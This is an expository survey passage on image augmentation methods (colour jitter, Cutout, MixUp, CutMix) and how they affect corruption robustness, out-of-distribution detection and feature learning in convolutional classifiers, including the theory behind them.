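# Image augmentation and robustness in convolutional classifiers: colour jitter, MixUp and CutMix under distortion and on unfamiliar inputs

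## The augmentations, and how robustness and detection are measured

Image augmentation alters training pictures at random, so that a classifier trains on many versions of each one. A photograph of a cat may be mirrored in one pass over the data, then slightly redder and missing a corner in the next. Developers adopted these techniques mainly because they raise accuracy on ordinary test pictures. When a classifier is used outside benchmarks, it also matters whether it stays accurate on noisy, blurred or otherwise distorted pictures, and whether its outputs give any sign that a picture shows something absent from training. An augmentation can improve one of these properties and harm the other. Both effects come from changes in the features the network learns, which are patterns in the input that some part of the network responds to.

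### Convolutional classifiers and their training

A convolutional classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small filters (often three pixels by three) slide across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds the products, and a function then sets negative sums to zero. The output is a map of where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to those maps, so they can detect larger and more complex patterns than the edges and colour spots that early filters typically detect.

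Near the end, a typical network averages each map over the whole image, which leaves a single list of numbers. This list is the output of the penultimate layer, and it serves as a compact description of the image. The final layer turns it into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

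The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and its softmax probability is the network's stated confidence.

Training starts from random weights. Each image's label is a list y with a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else, and a loss function, usually cross-entropy, −Σ_k y_k log p(k), measures how far the predicted probabilities p(k) are from that list. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training set, batch by batch, for many passes (epochs). Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that the average loss constrains the network only at the training images, and that a large network can make it small by memorising them. Augmentation replaces each training image with a neighbourhood of altered images around it. The designer of the augmentation decides what counts as a neighbour, and therefore which differences between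 pictures the network should ignore.

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, with 10,000 kept for testing. CIFAR-100 is harder because some of its classes look alike (five are kinds of tree). ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually take them at 224 by 224 pixels. Clean accuracy is the share of undistorted test images that a network classifies correctly, and clean error is the share it misclassifies. The most common networks are ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and shortcut connections between layers, and WideResNet-28-10, a shallower and wider relative often used on CIFAR.

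### Augmentations that change only the image

The oldest procedures are cropping and flipping. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes the standard scheme for CIFAR, which adds a border of 4 black pixels on every side, cuts a random 32 by 32 window from the resulting 40 by 40 image, and mirrors it left to right with probability one half. For ImageNet, the classic version cuts a random 224 by 224 window from an image scaled to 256 pixels. Both operations are based on the assumption that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted a few pixels or mirrored. Almost every experiment on augmentation uses cropping and flipping in all its runs, including the "baseline", so baseline networks have seldom been trained on unaltered images.

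Colour jitter changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by random amounts and leaves its label alone. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2013) describes an early version, used in an entry to that year's ImageNet competition. For each training image, Howard's program adjusted contrast, brightness and colour in random order, each with a strength drawn between 0.5 and 1.5, where 1 leaves the image unchanged. Current versions add a small random shift of hue. Howard's stated aim was to make the network insensitive to these properties. His top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong) fell from 40.7% to 37.5%, but the effect of the colour changes alone is unknown because he also widened the area from which he took crops and averaged predictions over more views of each test image. With the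 older set of ten test views the error was 39.1%, which suggests that the colour changes and wider crops together account for about half of the gain.

DeVries and Taylor's Cutout picks a random pixel in the image, centres a square of fixed size on it, and sets everything inside to zero. They first shift the pixel values to average zero, so the square has roughly the average tone of the dataset and has little effect on the network's internal statistics. Letting the square extend past the edge of the image proved critical for good results. They explain that the network needs some training examples in which most of the picture remains visible; keeping the square inside the image but applying it only half the time worked about as well. The size of the removed area matters more than its shape, and the best square was 16 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the image's area, but only 8 on CIFAR-100,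 perhaps because telling an oak from a maple depends on small details. Beyond the best size, accuracy falls, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout.

DeVries and Taylor were motivated by occlusion, since real objects are often partly hidden behind other things. They also wanted the network to use the whole picture instead of a few telling details. Their original version targeted those details by covering the region to which the network had responded most strongly in the previous epoch. Covering squares at random positions worked just as well, so they kept that simpler method.

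Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) proposed almost the same idea in the same month in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*. Their procedure leaves half of the images untouched. For the other half, it picks a rectangle at a random position, with an area between 2% and 40% of the image and a height-to-width ratio between 0.3 and about 3.3, and starts again if the rectangle does not fit inside the image. Every pixel in the rectangle then gets a random value from 0 to 255. Filling the rectangle with the average ImageNet colour worked about equally well, and solid black or white somewhat worse. In a control experiment, they spread the random values over scattered pixels instead of a solid block. Clean accuracy did not improve, and it dropped quickly as the share of noisy pixels grew.

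### Augmentations that also mix the label

Training with crops, colour changes or erased patches assumes that the correct label stays the same. MixUp and CutMix instead each combine two training images, usually of different classes, and give the network a label that is partly one class and partly the other.

MixUp, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, takes a weighted average of the two images, pixel by pixel, and the same weighted average of their labels:

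x̃ = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂

ỹ = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image shows a cat, and the second shows a dog. A pixel with the value 200 in the cat image and 50 in the dog image becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155 in the blend. The label becomes 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the loss on the blend is 0.7 times the loss for the label "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for the label "dog". This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match those proportions, so a confident prediction of "cat" gives a higher loss than a prediction of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

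For each batch or pair, the program draws a new λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric about one half and whose shape depends on α. With α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. As α approaches zero, the draws concentrate near 0 and 1, and MixUp becomes close to ordinary training on single images. With α = 0.2, a common choice for ImageNet, about two draws in three give one of the images more than 90% of the weight. With α = 1, the usual choice for CIFAR, only one draw in five does. Two papers that both report using MixUp may therefore have trained their networks on rather different images.

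Zhang and colleagues designed MixUp to reduce memorisation. They argue that training on blends pushes the network to change its output linearly as one image turns into another, which reduces erratic behaviour between and around the training points. They also report that blending only images with the same label did not bring the gains that came from mixing classes. On ImageNet, the benefit was larger with longer training. MixUp lowered ResNet-50's error from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 epochs, and from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the error of a smaller 18-layer network from 25.6% to 21.1%.

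CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cuts a rectangle out of one image and pastes it into another at the same position. The formula uses a mask M, a grid of ones with zeros inside the rectangle, and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

ỹ = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

Here λ is the share of the area that still belongs to the first image. Yun and colleagues draw it from Beta(1, 1), which makes all shares equally likely. For an image of width W and height H, they set the width of the box to W·√(1 − λ) and its height to H·√(1 − λ), so that the box covers a share 1 − λ of the area. With λ = 0.75 and a 224 by 224 image, each side of the box is 224 × √0.25 = 112 pixels. A 112 by 112 piece of the dog picture then covers a quarter of the cat picture, and the label is 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog.

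The procedure centres the box on a random pixel, so the box often crosses the border. The program then clips off the part outside the image and recomputes λ from the remaining area. If the 112-pixel box has its centre 28 pixels from the left edge and halfway down, only 84 of its columns lie inside the image. The pasted piece covers 84 × 112 = 9,408 of 50,176 pixels, or 18.75%, and the label becomes 0.8125 for cat and 0.1875 for dog. Averaged over all positions and values of λ, the pasted piece should cover about 32% of the image, whereas with λ drawn uniformly it would cover half if boxes were never clipped.

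Yun and colleagues proposed CutMix to fix a defect in each of its predecessors. Cutout and random erasing discard pixels the network could have learned from, and MixUp overlays two images, which looks unnatural. A CutMix image contains only real image content, and every part of it carries information about one of the two labels. When they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs, the error was 23.68% for the baseline, 22.93% with Cutout, 22.58% with MixUp and 21.40% with CutMix. On CIFAR-100, with the larger PyramidNet-200, CutMix reduced the error from 16.45% to 14.47%, while Cutout did not improve on the baseline (16.53%).

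The ranking of CutMix above MixUp should be treated with some caution, because part of CutMix's advantage may come from the choice of α. Yun and colleagues tried MixUp on ImageNet with α at 0.5 and 1.0 and kept 1.0, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found values from 0.1 to 0.4 best on that dataset and had warned that large values lead to underfitting. Zhang and colleagues also reported a lower error for MixUp, 22.1% after fewer epochs, compared with 22.58% in Yun and colleagues' comparison. The two groups used different code, so these figures are not exactly comparable.

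A second experiment by the same group separates the effect of the pasted pixels from that of the mixed label. They trained one CIFAR-100 network on CutMix images but gave each image only the label of the class that filled the larger area. The error was 15.89%, so pasting alone brought a little over a quarter of the full gain of almost two percentage points, and the rest depended on mixing the labels. Label mixing also changes how confident the network is trained to be, whereas colour jitter and erasing always train it towards full confidence in a single class.

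### Automatic policies and current recipes

Choosing operations and strengths by hand is tedious, so researchers have tried to automate it. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to search for policies built from pairs of operations, each with its own probability and strength. The search took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) applies N randomly chosen operations at one shared strength M, so the user tunes only those two numbers. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) applies one random operation at a random strength to each image and needs no tuning.

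All three policies use nearly the same list of operations, which includes geometric ones such as rotation and shear, as well as changes to brightness, contrast and colour. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAugment search selected mostly colour operations. Training with any of these policies therefore already includes a form of colour jitter, so an experiment that adds colour jitter measures only the effect of having more of it.

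| Method | Label | Network and dataset | Clean error without → with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter, wider crops and more test views | unchanged | 8-layer network, ImageNet | 40.7% → 37.5% | Howard |
| Cutout | unchanged | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.87% → 3.08% | DeVries and Taylor |
| Random erasing | unchanged | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.80% → 3.08% | Zhong and colleagues |
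| MixUp, α = 0.2, 200 epochs | mixed | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.6% → 22.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CutMix, α = 1, 300 epochs | mixed | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.68% → 21.40% | Yun and colleagues |
| RandAugment | unchanged | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.7% → 22.4% | Cubuk and colleagues |
| TrivialAugment | unchanged | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.80% → 21.93% | Müller and Hutter |

The methods can't be ranked by comparing rows, because differences in training set-up also affect the results. Those differences alone account for a gap of 0.9 percentage points between the ResNet-50 baselines for RandAugment and TrivialAugment, about as much as TrivialAugment's whole gain.

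These figures are old, and current practice combines the methods. According to Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, the best image classification checkpoints distributed with the software library PyTorch use TrivialAugment, CutMix, MixUp and random erasing, a combination that dates from 2021. Cropping and flipping are also standard. Because all of the methods changed at once, we can't use such a checkpoint to isolate the effect of any one. Other methods were designed with distorted images in mind, among them AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image, and PixMix, which mixes in fractals and similar patterns.

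### Measuring robustness to corruption

A corruption is a distortion that leaves the true class unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer averaged over a set of such distortions. This is an average-case measure, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change an attacker could compute for a particular network.

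Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each is applied at five levels of severity, which makes 75 distorted versions of each of the 50,000 images. They made CIFAR-10-C in the same way, and CIFAR-100-C follows the same pattern. All the corruptions are simulated by computer. The fog, for example, is a procedurally generated haze laid over a clear photograph.

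The benchmark's rules discourage but do not forbid training on the test corruptions, and they require researchers to disclose it if they do. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network copes with distortions it has not met in training. Colour jitter partly conflicts with this aim. Brightness and contrast changes are among its standard operations and also among the fifteen corruptions, so a network trained with it has already met mild forms of two of them.

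Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, the eight-layer design that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate of the network under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

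and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the fifteen corruptions, usually in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. A network that misclassifies 60% of images under some corruption where AlexNet misclassifies 80% has a corruption error of 75 for it. ResNet-50 with ordinary training has an mCE of 76.7, ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. The figure 76.7 does not mean that the network gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong.

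Many papers that use CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C report the plain average of the error rates, without dividing by AlexNet's, and some still call it mCE. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives both formulas for ImageNet-C and adds that research groups have used slightly different pipelines even on that benchmark. Siedel and colleagues report average accuracy, where higher is better, sometimes over the fifteen standard corruptions and sometimes over a longer list that includes the benchmark's extra ones. Results labelled as corruption robustness may therefore differ in scale, direction or the corruptions they cover, so they are comparable only within a single paper or after checking the definitions.

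Even a correctly computed mCE mixes a network's error on clean images with the error that corruption adds. If an augmentation lowers clean error from 24% to 20% and error under corruption from 60% to 56%, the mCE improves, but corruption still adds 36 percentage points. To isolate that increase, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts clean error from each term in both the numerator and the denominator before dividing. In their results, the mCE fell considerably between AlexNet and ResNet, but the relative mCE rose slightly, so the newer networks did better on corrupted images only because they did better on all images. Every augmentation in the table above also lowers clean error, so any apparent gain in robustness may have the same explanation.

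### Measuring the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with ten classes assigns one of them to every picture, even a picture that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying such inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Most methods are post-hoc detectors, which use a trained classifier, without changing it, to compute a score for how familiar an input looks. The user accepts inputs that score above a chosen threshold and flags the rest.

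Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence in its own answer. Confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so the score can separate the two even when confidence on the unfamiliar inputs is high. That confidence can be very high: their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. A CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, none of which belonged to its classes, but the score still separated them well from CIFAR-10 test images.

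The maximum logit is the network's largest raw score, taken before the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, recommended it for datasets with many similar classes, because the softmax can split probability between those classes even when the input is familiar. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes receives a familiar dog that could be either of two breeds, and it gives both breeds a logit of 12 and every other class 0. The maximum softmax probability is about 0.50. If an unfamiliar object gets a single logit of 8 and 0 elsewhere, its maximum probability is about 0.75. Softmax confidence therefore ranks the unfamiliar object as more familiar than the dog, while the maximum logit ranks them correctly, 12 against 8. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so it discards their overall level, which in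 this example distinguishes the familiar input from the unfamiliar one.

Detectors are usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything lower means the detector tends to score unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. If three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. How much the maximum logit improves on softmax confidence depends on the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858 for a network trained on 365 kinds of scene and from 0.852 to 0.872 for ImageNet, but barely raised it for CIFAR-10.

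The advantage does not seem universal. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that the maximum logit ignores every class but one, and that a softmax score with an adjustable temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, generally separates the two groups better. The arguments about overall level and about the other classes are both sound within limits, and which matters more probably depends on the network and its classes.

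Both of these scores are computed from the logits, whereas the nearest-neighbour score uses the penultimate layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) passes every training image through the network and stores its penultimate features φ(x), rescaled to length 1 as z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖. It does the same for the test image, then measures the distance from that image's z to the k-th nearest z in the training set. A large distance marks the input as unfamiliar. Unlike earlier distance methods, which fitted bell-shaped distributions to the training features, this method makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. It does assume that the network places unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones, which depends on the features it learned in training.

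AUROC can overstate how well a detector works in use, because it averages over all thresholds while a user has to pick one. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar ones. For the ImageNet network above, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.872 and an FPR95 of 35.8%. Those figures are also averages over tests with very different results. The same detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Gaussian noise and 0.77 on photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes. The same network can therefore score differently on a benchmark heavy in synthetic noise than on one heavy in natural photographs.

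Calibration is a neighbouring property that is easy to confuse with detection. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE), as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets it out, sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence and takes the weighted average of the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ_i (n_i / n) · |accuracy(i) − confidence(i)|

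where n_i is the number of predictions in bin i and n the total. If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct, its gap is 0.1. ECE normally uses familiar test images, so it contains no information about unfamiliar ones. In an extreme case a classifier could state 80% confidence on every input it ever receives and be right on 80% of the familiar ones. Its ECE would be zero, and its softmax confidence would be useless as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.5. Methods that mix labels change a network's confidence directly, so they can improve ECE without bringing any improvement in detection.

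### Two goals that pull apart

Robustness concerns covariate shift, in which the images look different from the training set but show the same classes, as when fog or a cheap lens degrades them. ImageNet-C is a pure case of this. Detection concerns semantic shift, in which the images show classes that were absent from training, such as a zebra given to a network trained only on cats and dogs. The two shifts often occur together in practice, for example when a new camera in a new place also records new animals.

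The literature has not always distinguished distorted inputs from unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted realistically distorted inputs among the ways to supply out-of-distribution examples, whereas three years later Hendrycks and colleagues required their test anomalies to come from categories absent from the network's training data. A detector that flags a blurred cat is correct under the broader definition but raises a false alarm under the narrower one, because the classifier could have given the right answer.

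Under the narrower definition, robustness and detection require opposite responses to a strange-looking picture. The network should still classify a blurred cat as a cat, and its internal representation of the blurred cat should stay close to that of a sharp one. It should flag an animal of an unknown class as unfamiliar, even when the photograph is crisp and the animal has four legs, fur and pointed ears like the cats in the training set. Augmentation aims at robustness by training the network to ignore differences, but it provides no way to identify in advance which of those differences would have distinguished the unknown animal.

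## What mathematical models predict about the features learned

Nobody can list all the features that identify a cat in a real photograph, so it is hard to say which of them a network has learned. Theorists avoid this problem by building artificial images from known features. They train a very small network on these images, with and without augmentation, and prove which features it learns in each case. The proofs are exact, but they apply only to the artificial images.

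### Images made of features and noise

*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) gives the most detailed model of these two augmentations. Each image in the model belongs to one of two classes and consists of patches, each a long list of numbers. One patch, at a random position, holds a feature, a fixed vector of length 1 that marks the image's class. Each class has several features, some common, some rare and some extremely rare. For the class "cat", faces might be common and tails rare. A second patch holds strong random noise, which differs in every image and is unrelated to the class, and a faint copy of a common feature. This feature is taken from either class at random, so it points to the wrong class half of the time. The remaining patches hold weak background noise.

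The network has two filters, w₊ and w₋, one for each class. It applies both to every patch, passes the results through a function φ that shrinks negative values, and adds up the differences:

f(X) = Σ_p [φ(w₊·x_p) − φ(w₋·x_p)]

A positive output means the first class and a negative output means the second. Because f is a sum over patches, each patch makes its own contribution to the output, so "learning a feature" has an exact meaning. f has learned a feature when the patch containing it pushes the output clearly towards the right class.

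The network can fit a training image by learning the image's feature, which also helps on new images, or by aligning its filters with the noise in that particular image. The second way is memorisation, which is useless on new images because the same noise never occurs again.

### Plain training, Cutout and CutMix

Gradient descent ends up relying on whichever it learns faster, the features or the noise. Early in training, every image pulls the filters towards its own patches with about the same force, so the response to a feature grows in proportion to the number of training images that contain it. Only one image pulls towards any given noise patch, but that patch can be a long vector, and the response to it grows with its squared length. Suppose 40,000 images share a common feature, 4,000 a rare one and 1,000 an extremely rare one, and that the squared length is 10,000 for strong noise patches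 and 2,000 for background patches. The network then learns the common feature first, followed by the strong noise, the rare feature, the background noise and the extremely rare feature. Oh and Yun's central assumption is that the speeds follow this order, with wide gaps between them.

In plain training, the network quickly learns the common features and so classifies the images that contain them correctly. On the other images, the filters fit the strong noise before they learn the rare feature. Once the network classifies those images correctly and with some confidence, their loss is close to zero and they barely change the filters, so the network never learns the rare feature well. When a new image contains a rare feature, the network responds only weakly to it, and the image's noise is different from the noise in the training images. The network's answer then depends on the faint copy of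 a common feature and is right half of the time.

Cutout sets a random selection of patches to zero. Some of the altered copies lack the strong noise patch, so the network has to fit them using only the feature and the background noise. It learns a rare feature because it fits that feature faster than the background noise (4,000 against 2,000 in the example). It still fits the background noise faster than an extremely rare feature, so it doesn't learn that feature, and Cutout cannot remove all the background patches at once.

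CutMix changes the task because a network cannot match mixed labels by relying on one informative patch. Take a cat image and a dog image of eight patches each, and let CutMix copy three of the cat's patches into the dog image. The label is 3/8 cat whichever three are copied. If the network drew all its evidence for "cat" from the face, its output would favour "cat" too much when the three patches included the face and too little when they did not. Over all possible selections, the loss is lowest when every patch of the cat image contributes the same amount. Oh and Yun prove this by rewriting the loss as a convex function of the patches' contributions, which lets them describe its minimum exactly. At the minimum, all patches from the training images of a class contribute equally, regardless of what they contain or how rare that content is.

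A network trained with CutMix therefore responds as strongly to an extremely rare feature as to a common one, and as strongly again to every patch of noise in the training set. It memorises noise as well as learning the features, whereas a network trained without augmentation memorises noise instead of learning the rarer features. The noise in a new image is unfamiliar and contributes little, so the feature determines the classification.

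The three theorems share a set of assumptions. The patches have very many dimensions, far more than there are training images. Each image has at least eight patches, the starting weights and the training steps are tiny, and even an extremely rare feature occurs in a fair number of training images. Under these conditions, and with probability close to one, Oh and Yun prove the following:

- Plain training reaches a point after which the network classifies every training image correctly but only guesses on new images with rare or extremely rare features.
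- Cutout also reaches perfect accuracy on the training images, and the network then guesses only on new images with extremely rare features.
- CutMix reaches a point at which the loss has almost stopped changing with the weights, the network classifies every original training image correctly, and its accuracy on new images is nearly perfect.

If 80% of images have a common feature, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one, accuracy on new images is 90% with plain training, 97.5% with Cutout and almost 100% with CutMix. The results for plain training and Cutout hold at every later step up to a very distant limit, so longer training does not help. The CutMix result is weaker because it guarantees only that the model reaches this accuracy at some step.

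Oh and Yun also simulated the model with 300 images, three patches per image and the same 80/15/5 split, and found the predicted pattern, although their settings did not meet the assumptions of their proof. By the rule of speeds, the network should have learned the background noise (squared length about 45) faster than the rare feature (in about 22 images per class), yet with Cutout it still learned the rare feature. The conclusions seem to hold beyond the conditions of the proof, but learning speed is then not the full explanation.

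Their test on real photographs gives weaker support. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, classified the other nine tenths, and looked up a published regularity score for each misclassified image, which is low for hard, atypical images. If Cutout and CutMix teach rarer features, the images still misclassified should be harder and so have lower scores. The average score was 0.687 for plain training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. This order matches the prediction, but the differences are small compared with the spread within each group, and the score measures the rarity of features only indirectly.

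### Flips, crops and MixUp in similar models

Oh and Yun adapted their model from *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022), which studies augmentations that leave the label unchanged. If most cows in a training set face right, a network may learn the right-facing cow and memorise the few that face left. Mirroring the images makes the two views equally frequent. In the paper's mathematical model, augmentation turns each feature into every other one, so all of them occur equally often. Shen and colleagues prove that the network fits the training set after learning only the dominant feature if it is trained without augmentation, but learns all the features if it is trained with it. Their theorem covers training only until the network first classifies all training images correctly by a clear margin. It does not establish whether longer training without augmentation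 would pick up the other features, a question that Oh and Yun answer for their own model.

Shen and colleagues ran two experiments on CIFAR-10 whose results are not well explained by the usual view that flips and crops teach a network to ignore orientation and position. In one, they added a row of random pixels to training pictures of cats and dogs as a false clue, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test pictures had no such row. Shifting the row alone by up to two pixels in each epoch could improve test accuracy, even where the row's position still identified the class. This is probably because the network learns a moving clue more slowly, which leaves more for it to learn from the animals. In the other experiment, half of the 50,000 training pictures were independent photographs, and the other half were altered copies, one fixed copy per photograph. Accuracy came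 close to that of a network trained on 50,000 independent photographs, although a single altered copy per picture seems too little to teach a general indifference to position.

Mirroring can balance two features only if it turns one into the other. It doesn't turn a brown cow into a black one, or a front view into a side view. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses these examples to motivate a model of MixUp in which the rare feature need not resemble the common one and can occur in only about 10 of 10,000 training images. Plain training fails as before, and its error on new images is at least about half the share of rare-feature images.

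MixUp helps because it sometimes blends a common feature v and a rare feature v′ of the same class into one patch, λv + (1 − λ)v′. A filter that already responds to v also responds to this patch, and gradient descent then moves the filter towards the whole patch, including v′. As the filter's response to v grows quickly, its response to v′ grows too, until the rare feature is learned strongly enough to outweigh the misleading noise in new images. Zou and colleagues prove that the error on new images falls almost to zero at some point in training.

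Strong colour jitter might balance brown and black cows the way mirroring balances left and right. This is only an analogy, because none of these proofs deals with colour.

MixUp and CutMix help at different stages of training. In the analysis by Zou and colleagues, MixUp helps early, and in their experiments, networks trained with MixUp only for the first part of the run did as well as or better than those that used it throughout. Networks trained with CutMix learn the extremely rare features late, as training approaches the minimum of the loss. Oh and Yun take this as a sign that the two methods work through different mechanisms. If they are right, switching off CutMix early should hurt performance more than switching off MixUp early.

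### MixUp as a penalty on derivatives

A second line of theory makes no assumptions about features and rewrites the MixUp loss in a more familiar form. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) and *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) did this independently.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the average loss stays the same if each MixUp blend gets only one of its two labels, chosen at random with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Grouping the terms by the chosen label shows that MixUp is equivalent to keeping the label of each training image x and moving the image a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards a random training image r. In this form, λ follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution, which gives the labelled image more weight on average. The average fraction moved is α/(2α + 1), which is one third for α = 1 and one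 seventh for α = 0.2.

If the move is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

MixUp loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

The terms R₁ and R₂ contain the first derivatives of the network's output f with respect to the pixels, and R₃ contains the second derivatives. For two classes, with p the predicted probability of the first class,

R₂ = ½ · E[(1 − λ)²] · average over x of { p(1 − p) · E_r[(∇f(x)·(r − x))²] }

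The quantity ∇f(x)·(r − x) is the rate at which the output changes as x moves towards r. R₂ is therefore large for a network whose output changes sharply between training images, and minimising the MixUp loss discourages such changes. The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, which would remove the penalty for very confident predictions. Carratino and colleagues point out that mixed labels keep predictions from becoming that confident, so the penalty still applies even to easy images.

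Changing an image x by a small amount δ changes the output by about ∇f(x)·δ, which is at most the length of ∇f(x) times the length of δ. A network with small derivatives is therefore stable against small changes in every direction, including the worst one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that the approximate MixUp loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under the worst possible change of a certain size, so a low MixUp loss guarantees a low loss under that change. The proof applies to two-class ReLU networks that already classify all their training images correctly.

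The guarantee covers only small changes to an input. The size of the largest change covered equals the average fraction moved, times the length of the shortest training input, times the smallest absolute cosine between an input and the gradient at that input. In an experiment with 100 random points, the smallest absolute cosine after training was 0.06, which with α = 1 would guarantee stability against changes of about 2% of an input's length. Many points had much larger cosines, so the typical protection is probably better. Still, fog or heavy noise usually changes a picture by far more than 2%, and the researchers expect protection only against small attacks.

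Carratino and colleagues expand the same loss around different points and derive a different form of the penalty. In their version, MixUp first shrinks every image and label towards the dataset average, then adds random noise to both. With α = 1, each moves a quarter of the way to the average, so with ten equally frequent classes the correct class gets a label of 0.775 and each of the others 0.025. Their main penalty pulls the network's derivatives towards those of a linear model fitted to the data, whereas R₂ on its own would pull them towards zero. MixUp therefore favours an output that changes steadily from one class to another over a flat one. For a linear model with squared error, MixUp has no effect on the fitted weights.

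Carratino and colleagues attribute this tendency towards linearity to mixing images and labels with the same weight. However, Zou and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with separate weights for image and label, both between one half and one. Accuracy was about as high with independent random weights as with equal ones, and also when the label weight fell as the image weight rose. They trained the networks without cropping, flipping or weight decay, so perhaps almost any regularisation would have helped. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with linearity being the main source of MixUp's gains.

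*A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (Park, Yun and Chun, 2022) extends the expansion to a family of methods that includes both MixUp and CutMix, and to blends of more than two images. MixUp shifts every pixel value by the same fraction towards the second image, so the penalty applies equally to all pairs of pixels. CutMix changes only the pixels inside the pasted box, and two neighbouring pixels share a box more often than two distant ones, so the penalty falls more heavily on combinations of neighbouring pixels. However, an expansion for small changes is harder to justify for CutMix, because the box replaces its pixels completely.

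### Theoretical failures of mixing

Minimising the MixUp loss does not necessarily minimise the error on the original training images. Chidambaram and colleagues (2021) study how the classifier that minimises the MixUp loss performs on those images. Oh and Yun list this paper among those on MixUp's potential negative effects.

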